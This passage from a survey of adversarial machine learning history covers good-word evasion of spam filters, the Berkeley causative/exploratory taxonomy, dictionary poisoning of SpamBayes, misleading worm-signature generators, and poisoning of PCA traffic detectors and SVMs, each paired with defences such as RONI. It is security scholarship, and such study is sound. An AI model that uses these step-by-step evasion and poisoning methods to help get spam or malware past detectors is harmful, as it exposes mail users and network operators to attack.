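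The number of queries is the larger obstacle. A spammer would have to send 261,000 test messages to disguise a single advertisement well. Using a short list of common words reduces this number about tenfold but requires 11 more changes to the advertisement.

### Good-word attacks

A list of words that works for many messages is more useful to a spammer. Lowd and Meek studied such lists in their other 2005 paper, which covers good-word attacks, where a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. They measured how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past a filter.

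When spammers get no feedback from the filter, their choice of words matters a lot. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. The most frequent English words helped a little, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best approach was to choose words much more common in ordinary text than in spam. Against naive Bayes, 112 such words from 1987 Reuters news articles were enough. Against the maximum entropy filter, the spammer needed 735 words from the same source, but only 149 from old internet discussion groups. A spammer who cannot test the filter therefore also has to guess which source will work best against it.

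An attacker who gets feedback from the filter first finds a message that it only just blocks. The attacker then tests each dictionary word by adding it to this message, which a good word will usually get through. A slower version also ranks the good words by pairing them with bad ones, because the better a good word is, the worse the bad word it can outweigh.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
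|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Feedback, any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Feedback, best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But it gave some words very large weights, so an attacker who could find those words needed fewer of them than against naive Bayes. Accuracy on past mail therefore did not reliably predict security. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a setting that favours smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

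Graham-Cumming argued that withholding feedback easily defeats active attacks. This works against web bugs and delivery reports, but a spammer can also open an account with a large mail provider and see what arrives. Making the filter answer inconsistently does not help much, since the attacker can repeat each test and average the answers. Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. However, the simulated spammer kept using the old word lists, so the test does not show how long the benefit would last against a spammer who looked for new words.

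### From the spam game to later taxonomies

These papers made three parts of a threat model measurable: how undesirable a change is to the attacker, what the attacker knows, and how many queries the attacker can make. Lowd and Meek's results show why all three matter. They point out that a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes can reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but if a filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many. The search for the smallest change that fools a classifier later became central to work on deep networks, where attackers could use gradients to find such changes.

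Neither model covers corrupted training data. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the adversary never tampers with the training set, and the ACRE attacker queries a classifier that stays fixed. Both models cover only attackers who want false negatives, although Dalvi and colleagues mention false positives as a possible extension.

In his 2006 article, Graham-Cumming separated attacks that get spam delivered from those that make a filter block good mail. He discussed both as "Bayesian poisoning", including attacks that change only the message, which researchers would now call evasion. He also tried an attack on training, using a test filter that retrained itself on every message according to its own classification. He fed it spam messages whose text was a single random eight-letter word, which diluted the evidence attached to every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these messages to reduce the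 share of spam caught from 99.8% to just under 97%, so he considered the attack real but impractical. The Berkeley group's taxonomy later classed attacks on training as causative and those that leave training untouched as exploratory.

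## The three-axis taxonomy of 2006 to 2011

The Berkeley group put attacks on training and attacks on a finished classifier into one scheme. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, using the example of an intrusion detector, a program that sorts network traffic into normal and hostile. Barreno (2008) revised it in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and the group's 2010 paper applied it to spam filters. In the 2010 version, every attack has a place on three axes:

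| Axis | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | The attacker controls some of the training data |
| | Exploratory | The attacker leaves training alone and exploits the classifier's errors |
| Security violation | Integrity | Harmful inputs get through as false negatives |
| | Availability | The attacker denies service, usually by causing false positives |
| Specificity | Targeted | The attacker cares about one particular input |
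| | Indiscriminate | The attacker cares about a broad class of inputs |

The first axis concerns what the attacker can do, and the other two what the attacker wants. Barreno thought causative attacks were in one sense the more fundamental attacks on learning. Many kinds of software handle cleverly altered inputs badly, but only software that learns can learn a wrong rule from an attacker's examples.

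### One spam filter, eight attacks

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues illustrated the eight combinations with four imagined attacks on a spam filter, each in two variants:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Train the filter to block much of the legitimate mail |
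| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise whichever spam message will get through | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer corrupts the filter's training data before the real campaign. Suppose the sales pitch is "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which reads like harmless advice. Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words occur treats them identically, and training on the advice as legitimate mail makes it more likely to pass the pitch. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts. It is harder if the pitch contains a word such as "Viagra", which the filter already treats as strong evidence of spam.

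The causative availability attack uses messages that mix spam with ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it also counts the ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate mail. The group tested attacks of this type on SpamBayes.

Exploratory integrity attacks include the disguises spammers were already using, such as adding words common in legitimate email or substituting synonyms. A targeted spammer has to get one particular message past the filter, while an indiscriminate spammer can alter many different messages and see which get through, although sending so many variants may attract attention.

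In the example of an exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" field of a large spam campaign. The victim then receives so many bounced messages, out-of-office replies and angry complaints that legitimate mail becomes hard to find. This example fits its category poorly, because the replies are not spam and the filter may classify them all correctly, so the attack can deny service without causing any false positives. Barreno's thesis had a better example, in which an attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine and the intrusion detector responds by blocking that machine.

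### The exploratory and causative games

Barreno and colleagues also described each attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The attacker's position on the influence axis determines which game they play:

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H | The same |
| 2 | The attacker chooses a procedure for producing inputs during use | The attacker also chooses a procedure for influencing the training data |
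| 3 | Training data X come from a source outside the attacker's control | Training data X come from a source that the attacker has influenced |
| 4 | H learns a classifier, f, from X | The same |
| 5 | The attacker's procedure, which may depend on X and f, produces the test inputs, E | The same |
| 6 | Both players receive their costs | The same |

The attacker therefore acts only after training in the exploratory game, but both before and after it in the causative game. The total cost is:

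cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), over all inputs in E

Here x is an input, f(x) is the classifier's label for it, y is its true label, and C is the cost to the defender of that outcome. The other two axes determine the shape of C. C is high for false negatives in an integrity attack and for false positives in an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many.

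In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 legitimate messages, one of which is a bid for a contract. For an indiscriminate availability attack, C might be 1 for each legitimate message that the filter blocks. For a targeted attack on the bid, C might be 100 if the filter blocks the bid and 0 for everything else. If an attack blocks 200 ordinary messages but lets the bid through, C totals 200 by the indiscriminate measure and 0 by the targeted one. If it blocks only the bid, C totals 1 by the indiscriminate measure and 100 by the targeted one.

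The games are general enough to include the earlier work on spam. For example, Lowd and Meek's attacker uses a procedure that sends queries to f. Dalvi and colleagues' game differs in that the attacker cannot respond to the classifier currently in use, because the defender is always a step ahead. Their game also gives each player separate utilities, whereas Barreno and colleagues mostly assume, for simplicity, that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker equally.

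Barreno and colleagues used the games to organise defences but did not solve them. In the exploratory game, the defender must choose an algorithm before seeing any hostile input, so the defender benefits from limiting what the attacker can find out about the training data and the classifier. In the causative game, the defender can also remove suspicious training examples or choose an algorithm that a few bad examples cannot influence much. The 2006 paper had already matched defences to categories and suggested adding randomness to the classifier's decision boundary, the border between inputs it accepts and inputs it rejects. This should work best against targeted attacks, which depend on where the boundary lies near one input. The group called these ideas speculative and said that randomness would also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary data.

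### How the definitions changed

The third main version appeared in a paper with the same title as NIST's later guide, Huang, Joseph and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). Several definitions changed between versions:

| | 2006 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory attack | Discovers information, for example by probing the classifier | Exploits misclassifications | Discovers information about the classifier or its training data |
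| Availability violation | So many errors of both kinds that the system is unusable | Denial of service, usually through false positives | Both definitions |
| Privacy | A remark about the decision boundary | A topic for future research | A third security violation |
| Formal game | None | Two | One, in which control over training is optional |

The change in the definition of "availability" affects how researchers classify attacks. Suppose an attack makes a filter pass half of all spam and block a tenth of legitimate mail, so its owner switches it off. Under the 2006 definition, this is an availability violation. Under the definition that Barreno adopted in 2008 and the group kept in 2010, the missed spam counts towards integrity and only the blocked mail towards availability. Huang and colleagues use the 2006 wording in their list of categories and the 2010 wording in the explanation that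 follows.

Later researchers did not agree on what availability meant. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, kept the 2006 definition. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Microsoft's scheme, returned to the ordinary computer security definition of availability as assurance that authorised parties can access the system. By that definition, a filter that is running but blocks every message might still count as available.

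### Privacy as a third violation

Barreno and colleagues had already observed in the 2006 paper that someone who knows a classifier's decision boundary may be able to infer confidential information about its training data, but they did not give this privacy risk a separate category. Barreno's thesis added the example of a hospital spam filter trained on emails from medical staff. The filter's internal state may encode sensitive medical information, which an attacker might want even with no interest in getting spam delivered.

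In 2010, the group asked how to measure such leaks. Counting the leaked bits of information is not enough, because revealing a nine-digit social security number can do far more harm than revealing a nine-digit postal code.

Huang and colleagues made privacy a third security violation and combined it with both kinds of influence. An exploratory privacy attacker probes a released model or statistic to learn about the training data. A causative privacy attacker also plants training examples to make the system reveal something about the other examples.

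They describe an extreme case in which the attacker knows every record in a database except one. The attacker simulates the system's answers for each possible value of the missing record, queries the real system many times, and picks the value whose simulated answers match best. Differential privacy is a defence against this. It adds randomness to a system M so that, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and for any answer t:

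ln [P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

If ε is small enough, the answers for different values of the missing record are too similar for the attacker to tell apart with a reasonable number of queries. The added randomness also makes the answers less useful to everyone else.

With privacy included, the three axes give twelve combinations. But Huang and colleagues still explain specificity by how many inputs the classifier gets wrong, and a privacy attack need not cause any errors. A privacy attack could naturally be called targeted if it seeks one person's record, but they do not give this definition.

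### Gaps in the scheme

The exploratory availability category was nearly empty from the start. The 2006 paper did not separate the category's targeted and indiscriminate forms. When the group sorted published attacks in 2010, the only entry in the category was a study of denial-of-service attacks on systems that did not learn. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence training has easier methods than attacking the classifier. Biggio and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set the category aside as not currently of interest.

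Researchers who did use the category had no settled name for its attacks. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) gave the example of a "red herring" attack, in which junk data sets off false alarms. Barreno and colleagues used the same name for a causative integrity attack that makes a virus detector rely on irrelevant features.

The 2010 paper suggested a better example. Some spam filters analysed images, which took much longer than analysing text, so an attacker could delay mail by sending many pictures. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) explains that inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of computation. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge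 examples increased energy use and delay about thirtyfold in language-processing models that the attackers could inspect. One input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

A sponge example can leave the model's answer unchanged, so it violates availability only if the definition of an availability violation does not require errors. One proposed defence is to cap the energy a single input may use. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, later produced a similar effect by interfering with training, which makes the attack causative.

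The scheme also assumes two classes, harmful and harmless. Even SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", and Barreno and colleagues left classifiers with more than two classes to future research because false positives and false negatives do not extend easily to them. If a program that reads handwritten digits mistakes a 3 for a 7, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative. In deep learning, "targeted" means aimed at a chosen wrong output, and this sense of the word can describe such cases.

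Specificity was the least precise axis. The group always described it as a spectrum, but the kind of target also varies, from a message in three of the spam scenarios to a person's inbox in the fourth. "Indiscriminate" also has two meanings. An indiscriminate integrity attacker needs only one of many spam messages to get through, which is easier than delivering a particular message. An indiscriminate availability attacker wants to block as much mail as possible, which may be harder than blocking one message. The label therefore does not indicate how difficult or damaging an attack is.

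The taxonomy has no axis for what the attacker knows. Graham-Cumming's passive and active attacks on POPFile belong in the same category, although only the active one used feedback from the filter. In the 2010 games, the attacker's procedure can depend on the training data and the classifier, but how much the attacker knows depends on the application.

Huang and colleagues treated the attacker's knowledge separately, dividing it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. As in the 2010 paper, they assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, but they thought it more reasonable to assume that the data is secret. They also distinguished attackers who can insert a few examples of any kind from those who can alter many examples slightly. A spammer is usually the first kind of attacker, while someone who adds traffic to a busy network is the second, because every measurement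 also includes other people's traffic.

### How "exploratory" came to mean stealing information

The word "exploratory" was ambiguous from the beginning. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information, but their main example was finding an intrusion that the detector would miss. The 2010 definition dropped the reference to information, and Huang and colleagues restored it.

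Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, combined the two ideas in an attacker who probes a classifier to learn how it behaves and then uses this knowledge to evade it. Others counted only the first step as exploratory. Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, described exploratory attacks as attempts to learn about a system's algorithms and models, and treated evasion separately. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) also separated the two, and listed parameters and training data among the things an exploratory attacker may want. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, divided attacks into poisoning, evasion and exploratory attacks.

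*FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks of machine learning systems, still uses "exploratory" in the older sense, for attacks on deployed models in general, including evasion, membership inference and attacks that slow a model down. A good-word attack on a spam filter is therefore exploratory in *FRAME* and the Berkeley papers, but not in Chakraborty and colleagues' survey.

In the Berkeley taxonomy, influence and security violation are separate axes, so stealing information can be exploratory or causative. A single list of poisoning, evasion and exploratory attacks is easier to remember, but it mixes the two axes. In that list, Huang and colleagues' causative privacy attacker, who corrupts the training data to extract other people's records, would belong under both poisoning and exploratory attacks.

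## Poisoning of spam filters, worm signatures and anomaly detectors

Researchers now usually call the Berkeley group's "causative" attacks "poisoning" attacks. More than a decade before the first experiments on spam filters, theorists had asked how much corrupt training data a learning algorithm can tolerate.

### How much corrupt data a learner can survive

In 1993, Kearns and Li considered an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples and can give them any content and any label. As Barreno and colleagues summarise the result, the attacker can in general keep the learner from getting its error rate down to ε if:

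β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 4.8%. To see where the formula comes from, suppose a spam filter must choose between two rules that disagree only about newsletters, which make up 5% of genuine mail. Of 10,000 training messages, 476 come from the attacker and 9,524 are genuine. About 476 of the genuine messages are correctly labeled newsletters, and the attacker's 476 are newsletters with the wrong label. With equal numbers of both, the training data gives no basis for choosing between the rules. If the filter uses the wrong rule, it will misclassify 5% of its mail. Collecting more data does not help as long as the attacker's share stays the same.

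No learner can do better than the bound, but a particular program may fail with much less corrupt data. The bound also assumes that the attacker chooses the labels, which a spammer usually cannot do.

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues calculated exactly how much effort it takes to poison one simple learner. Their anomaly detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything outside as suspicious. It retrains on new points only if it has classified them as normal. To make it accept an intrusion well outside the sphere, the attacker's best strategy is to keep placing points on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. The same strategy works best against self-updating face templates.

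If the average already contains N points, the first attack point moves the centre by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on. The total after M points is at most ln (1 + M/N) radii, so moving the centre by D radii requires:

M ≥ N × (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 initial points, moving the detector by one radius takes about 1,720 attack points. Moving it by a second radius takes about 4,670 more, for a total of about 6,390. A detector already trained on a lot of clean data is therefore hard to move far.

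The attacker must also choose how quickly to proceed, because points placed early make the average harder to move later. If the detector starts with no data, moving its centre by D radii over T rounds of retraining takes at least [(T − 1)/(T − D)]^(T−1) points. A move of five radii takes 3,125 points in six rounds, about 200 in ten, and about 55 if the attacker has unlimited time. These figures assume that every new point comes from the attacker, which is the worst case for the defender.

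### Teaching SpamBayes to block real mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed an organisation that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its header, and the filter always trains on the attack messages as spam. This last condition is easy to meet because the messages are spam, and even a careful person would label them that way.

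The attack messages contain ordinary words. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. SpamBayes gives the word a spam score of 0.09 before smoothing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the filter then trains on 100 attack messages containing "invoice", the score rises to 0.67. Most words are rare, so a small number of attack messages can outweigh all the evidence from other messages.

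Adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the effect of the other words, so the optimal attack includes every word that might occur in legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated this attack with two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and called the resulting attacks dictionary attacks. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages made the filter so inaccurate that it would have been useless to most users.

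The 2010 paper gives a breakdown for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which 1% were attack messages. It shows how the filter then labelled legitimate mail:

| Training data | Legitimate | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues considered an "unsure" label nearly as bad as a false positive, since the user must still look through those messages.

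The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack, because each attack message was as long as a dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the larger training set, those built from the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and those built from the dictionary contained 7 times as many. Limiting the length of training messages would have stopped this form of the attack, but an attacker could then spread the words over more messages.

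A focused attack needs fewer words because it aims to block one message. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid could send spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff. The attacker does not need to guess the whole message, because words in the attack become much stronger evidence of spam while the other words in the bid become only slightly weaker evidence. In the tests with 1% attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words got 5% of targets blocked and another 65% marked "unsure". When the attacker guessed 90% of the words, the filter blocked 79% of targets and marked the rest "unsure".

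### Rejecting harmful training messages

The Berkeley group's main defence is called reject on negative impact, or RONI. It tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Train a filter on a small sample of existing mail and test it on another sample with known labels.
2. Add the new message to the training sample, retrain the filter and repeat the test.
3. Do this with several samples, and reject the message if it reduces accuracy much more than ordinary messages do.

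In a first trial, every dictionary message caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, in test sets of 50 messages. Ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 additional errors, so a threshold between these figures separated the two groups perfectly. In the larger trial in 2010, the defence also caught every dictionary message. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, but this did little harm. The filter correctly labelled 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%, perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes a filter less accurate.

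RONI mostly failed against focused attacks. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target message, RONI removed only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still blocked 66% of the targets. A focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet, so a test on old mail is unlikely to reveal the damage. RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in the group's unoptimised version, and it might reject the first examples of a new type of spam. The Berkeley taxonomy's third axis, which separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks, therefore predicted fairly well where the defence would work.

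### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Two years before these experiments, it was unclear whether poisoning was a practical threat to spam filters. Graham-Cumming observed in 2006 that vendors' opinions matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other types of filter, claimed that Bayesian poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed it had little effect. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

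The dispute was hard to settle because "Bayesian poisoning" covered both evading a trained filter and corrupting its training data, and an argument against one did not always apply to the other. Graham's point that spammers cannot guess each recipient's personal vocabulary is a fair objection to evasion by added words. It is much weaker against a dictionary attack on the training data, which does not need to guess because it includes nearly all of a recipient's words.

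Some evidence already suggested that training was vulnerable. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in both the training and test data of a filter. Graham-Cumming reports that the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Because the experiment changed both sets of data, its results do not show how much of the drop came from the altered training data.

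Graham-Cumming's doubts were reasonable for his own attack on training, which needed hundreds of thousands of one-word messages to get about 100 more spam messages delivered. Nelson and colleagues needed only 101 messages for an attack that created evidence against legitimate mail instead of diluting the evidence against spam. The difference in total words is smaller, since each of their messages had around 90,000 words or more. Graham-Cumming had himself suggested that longer messages might make his attack more efficient against some filters. The word "defeatable" proved largely accurate for dictionary attacks, which RONI caught, but not for focused attacks.

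### Worms that mislead their own signatures

A worm is a program that spreads between computers by exploiting a flaw in their software. Network operators can block it with a signature, a pattern of bytes found in the worm's traffic but rarely elsewhere. Worms can spread faster than people can analyse them, so in the mid-2000s researchers built systems that learn signatures automatically. One of these, Polygraph, learns them by comparing a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic. Its designers intended it for polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their code in each copy but must keep the few bytes that trigger the flaw.

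Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that a worm's author could mislead Polygraph even if every training sample had the correct label. One type of Polygraph signature lists all the byte strings that appear in every suspicious sample. In a red herring attack, the worm also carries strings it does not need, and the learner includes them in the signature. Later copies leave out one of these strings and no longer match. After the system corrects the signature using such a copy, the worm drops another string.

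In a simpler version, each copy includes each of α unnecessary strings with probability p, so the worm does not have to find out when the signature changes. After s samples, about α × p^s of the strings have appeared in every sample by chance and are still in the signature. A new copy escapes unless it contains all of them, so the expected share of copies that get through is:

1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 70% of copies after 100 samples and 15% after 500. Newsome and colleagues confirmed the formula with an attack on a real web server program, using 800 bytes of padding that the attack needed anyway.

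In a simulated outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, an ordinary polymorphic worm infected about 5,000 before the system had the five samples it needed for a good signature. A worm that dropped its red herrings one at a time infected 330,000. The simulation favoured the defenders by assuming that new signatures reached everyone instantly. A newer system, Hamsa, was more resistant to the random version, missing 5% of copies after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%. Hamsa stops adding strings to a signature once the signature causes few enough false positives, so it picks up fewer red herrings.

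Polygraph could also produce Bayesian signatures, which add up evidence much as a spam filter does. Red herrings had little effect on these, but Newsome and colleagues found another attack, the correlated outlier. The attacker chooses strings that tend to occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic and puts a few of them in each copy of the worm. The learner then counts them all as evidence of the worm, and legitimate traffic that contains the full set can look more suspicious than the worm.

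For example, suppose there are ten such strings, each found in 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm carries three of them. Each string is then six times as common in the worm as in legitimate traffic. A legitimate request with all ten gets a factor of 6^10 from them, while a copy of the worm gets only 6^3. The bytes that the worm needs make up the difference only if they occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 legitimate requests. Otherwise, any threshold that catches the worm also blocks the legitimate requests that contain all ten strings.

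Barreno and colleagues classified the correlated outlier as an availability attack, but this label is debatable because the same poisoned data can violate either availability or integrity, depending on the threshold the operator sets. The system blocks legitimate traffic if the threshold is low and lets the worm through if it is high.

### Fake worms and allergic reactions

An attacker who can also get false samples into the suspicious pool has more options. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a pool in which 80% of the samples were not worms. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that this held only for accidental noise. In their attack, each copy of the worm travels with a harmless fake sent to the same computer. A system that collects traffic by its source or destination usually puts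 both in the suspicious pool.

To cope with noise, Polygraph groups samples that share distinctive strings. Each fake shares some random bytes with its own copy of the worm but lacks the bytes that trigger the flaw. Polygraph therefore tends to pair each copy with its fake and learn a signature from the random bytes, which no other copy contains.

The fakes mislead Bayesian signatures in a different way. They contain overlapping fragments of a string that occurs in some legitimate traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", a browser version. A request from that browser contains all the fragments, and Polygraph counts each as separate evidence of a worm. In one test with one fake per worm, thresholds low enough to catch the worm also blocked at least 11.7% of innocuous traffic, and higher thresholds missed every copy.

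Polygraph produced three types of signature, and a defender needs only one that works. With one fake for each copy of the worm (50% noise), all three failed in 44% of runs with one choice of strings and in 20% with another. With two fakes per copy, all three failed in 62% and 85% of runs, respectively. Perdisci and colleagues ran these tests on their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public. In their tests, 50% noise was enough to make the system unreliable, but an attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of success would need more.

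One remedy is to run suspicious samples on a monitored computer and keep only those that take control of a program. This removes fake samples but does not stop red herrings, since those samples are real worms. Newsome and colleagues suggested also using the monitoring to find which bytes cause the infection, so that the signature ignores the rest.

Another group of attacks uses the signature system to block legitimate traffic. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, named this kind of attack after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances. One system they attacked, Autograph, treats a computer as infected if it scans the network for other machines. The attacker first scans the network to attract suspicion, then sends requests that resemble normal visits to a particular service. Autograph learns to block such requests.

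An obvious defence is to check each new signature against a collection of normal traffic before using it. In a second paper in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that this check is not enough if normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and presented two more advanced attacks that it cannot stop.

### Slow poisoning of traffic monitors

Some network monitors learn what normal traffic looks like without any examples of attacks. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied one such detector in *Antidote*. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns responsible for most of the variation in a set of measurements. On a large network, these might include the daily rise and fall in traffic across many connections. The detector treats variation along these patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much traffic does not fit them.

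An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic can prepare by sending extra traffic of varying volume along the route the flood will take. A PCA-based detector models normal traffic using the largest variations in its training data, so it includes this route's fluctuations among its normal patterns. When the flood comes, most of it fits those patterns and the detector raises no alarm.

In the group's first experiments, from 2008, the clean detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the connections on the route doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. This attack needed information about current traffic because it added the most when volume was already high. The group also tested a "boiling frog" strategy, in which the attacker increases the extra traffic a little each week, so that it looks normal to a detector retrained on the previous week's traffic.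 After three weeks of 5% increases, a flood had a 50% chance of getting through.

The defence in *Antidote* replaces ordinary PCA with a robust version. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each deviation from the average, so a few extreme values can have a large influence. The robust version uses a measure of spread that limits this influence.

Kloft and Laskov took up the question of limits on the attacker for a detector much like the sphere of 2006, in which a new point counts as normal if it is close enough to the average. Barreno and colleagues had allowed the attacker to supply all the new data. Kloft and Laskov showed that if the attacker supplies only a fixed share, there can be a maximum distance beyond which poisoning cannot move the average, however long it continues. The attacker's points pull the average towards the target by up to one radius, while genuine points pull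 it back by the distance it has already moved. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points and the detector learns from all the genuine ones, the two forces balance at:

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can move the centre by only about a ninth of a radius, and one who supplies half can move it by one radius. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound of 2006, which made a long attack difficult but never impossible. The guarantee depends on the detector continuing to receive and accept genuine traffic. If the average has moved so far that the detector rejects normal points, fewer of them can pull it back, so a sharp rise in false alarms is a useful warning sign.

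### Computing the most harmful example

The attacks described so far each exploit a weakness of a particular system. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed how to calculate a harmful training example for a whole family of classifiers, support vector machines. They used "poisoning" to mean a causative attack that injects crafted points into the training data. Newsome and colleagues had used the word more narrowly, for getting samples into the suspicious or innocuous pool to mislead the learner. They had listed red herrings, which are extra features in correctly labelled worms, as a separate attack. The 2012 definition includes red herrings.

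A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap between them as possible. Only some of the training examples, mainly those near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, determine where it lies. The attacker wants to add an example x that makes the retrained SVM as bad as possible on a separate set of m validation examples:

maximise over x: Σ max (0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), for k = 1 to m

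yₖ is the true class of validation example xₖ, written as +1 or −1, and f is the score from an SVM trained on the original data plus x. Each term is zero if the SVM classifies xₖ correctly with enough confidence, and grows as the score moves in the wrong direction.

Trying every possible x would take far too long. But the best boundary changes smoothly when x moves slightly, as long as the same training examples continue to determine it. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to x increases the error fastest:

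1. Copy an example from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Retrain the SVM with this example and calculate the gradient.
3. Change the example slightly in that direction.
4. Repeat until the error stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on SVMs trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart. In the examples they present, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image did much less harm. The attack also changed the poisoned images in ways that people can recognise. In the test with sevens and ones, it started from a seven labelled as a one and gradually straightened the lower part until the image looked more like a one.

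When one training image in 100 is poisoned, Kearns and Li's bound rules out only error rates of about 1% or less. The rise to 15% or 20% was therefore a weakness of this type of SVM with so little training data, and the bound allows for a learner that does better. Results also varied considerably between runs.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data and controlled the label, two advantages that spammers usually lack. Biggio and colleagues thought that similar data might work in place of the actual training data. The attack also depends on the wrong label, and a person who checked the images would probably have labelled the seven correctly, at least at the start. A spammer would also have to write a real message that produces the calculated features, a problem that the researchers left open.

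## Evasion of malware and intrusion detectors

Producing a real object with the calculated features is harder for malware than for email. An advertisement still works with twenty extra words in it, but a program may stop running if a few of its bytes change. An attacker therefore has to change the features the detector measures without changing what the malware does.

### Imitating normal activity

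Some intrusion detectors monitor a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. A design by Forrest and colleagues records every sequence of six consecutive calls that the program makes in normal use. It then counts later sequences that are not in this record and treats a large number as a sign of an intrusion. An intruder who takes over a mail program and makes it edit the password file will usually produce many such sequences.

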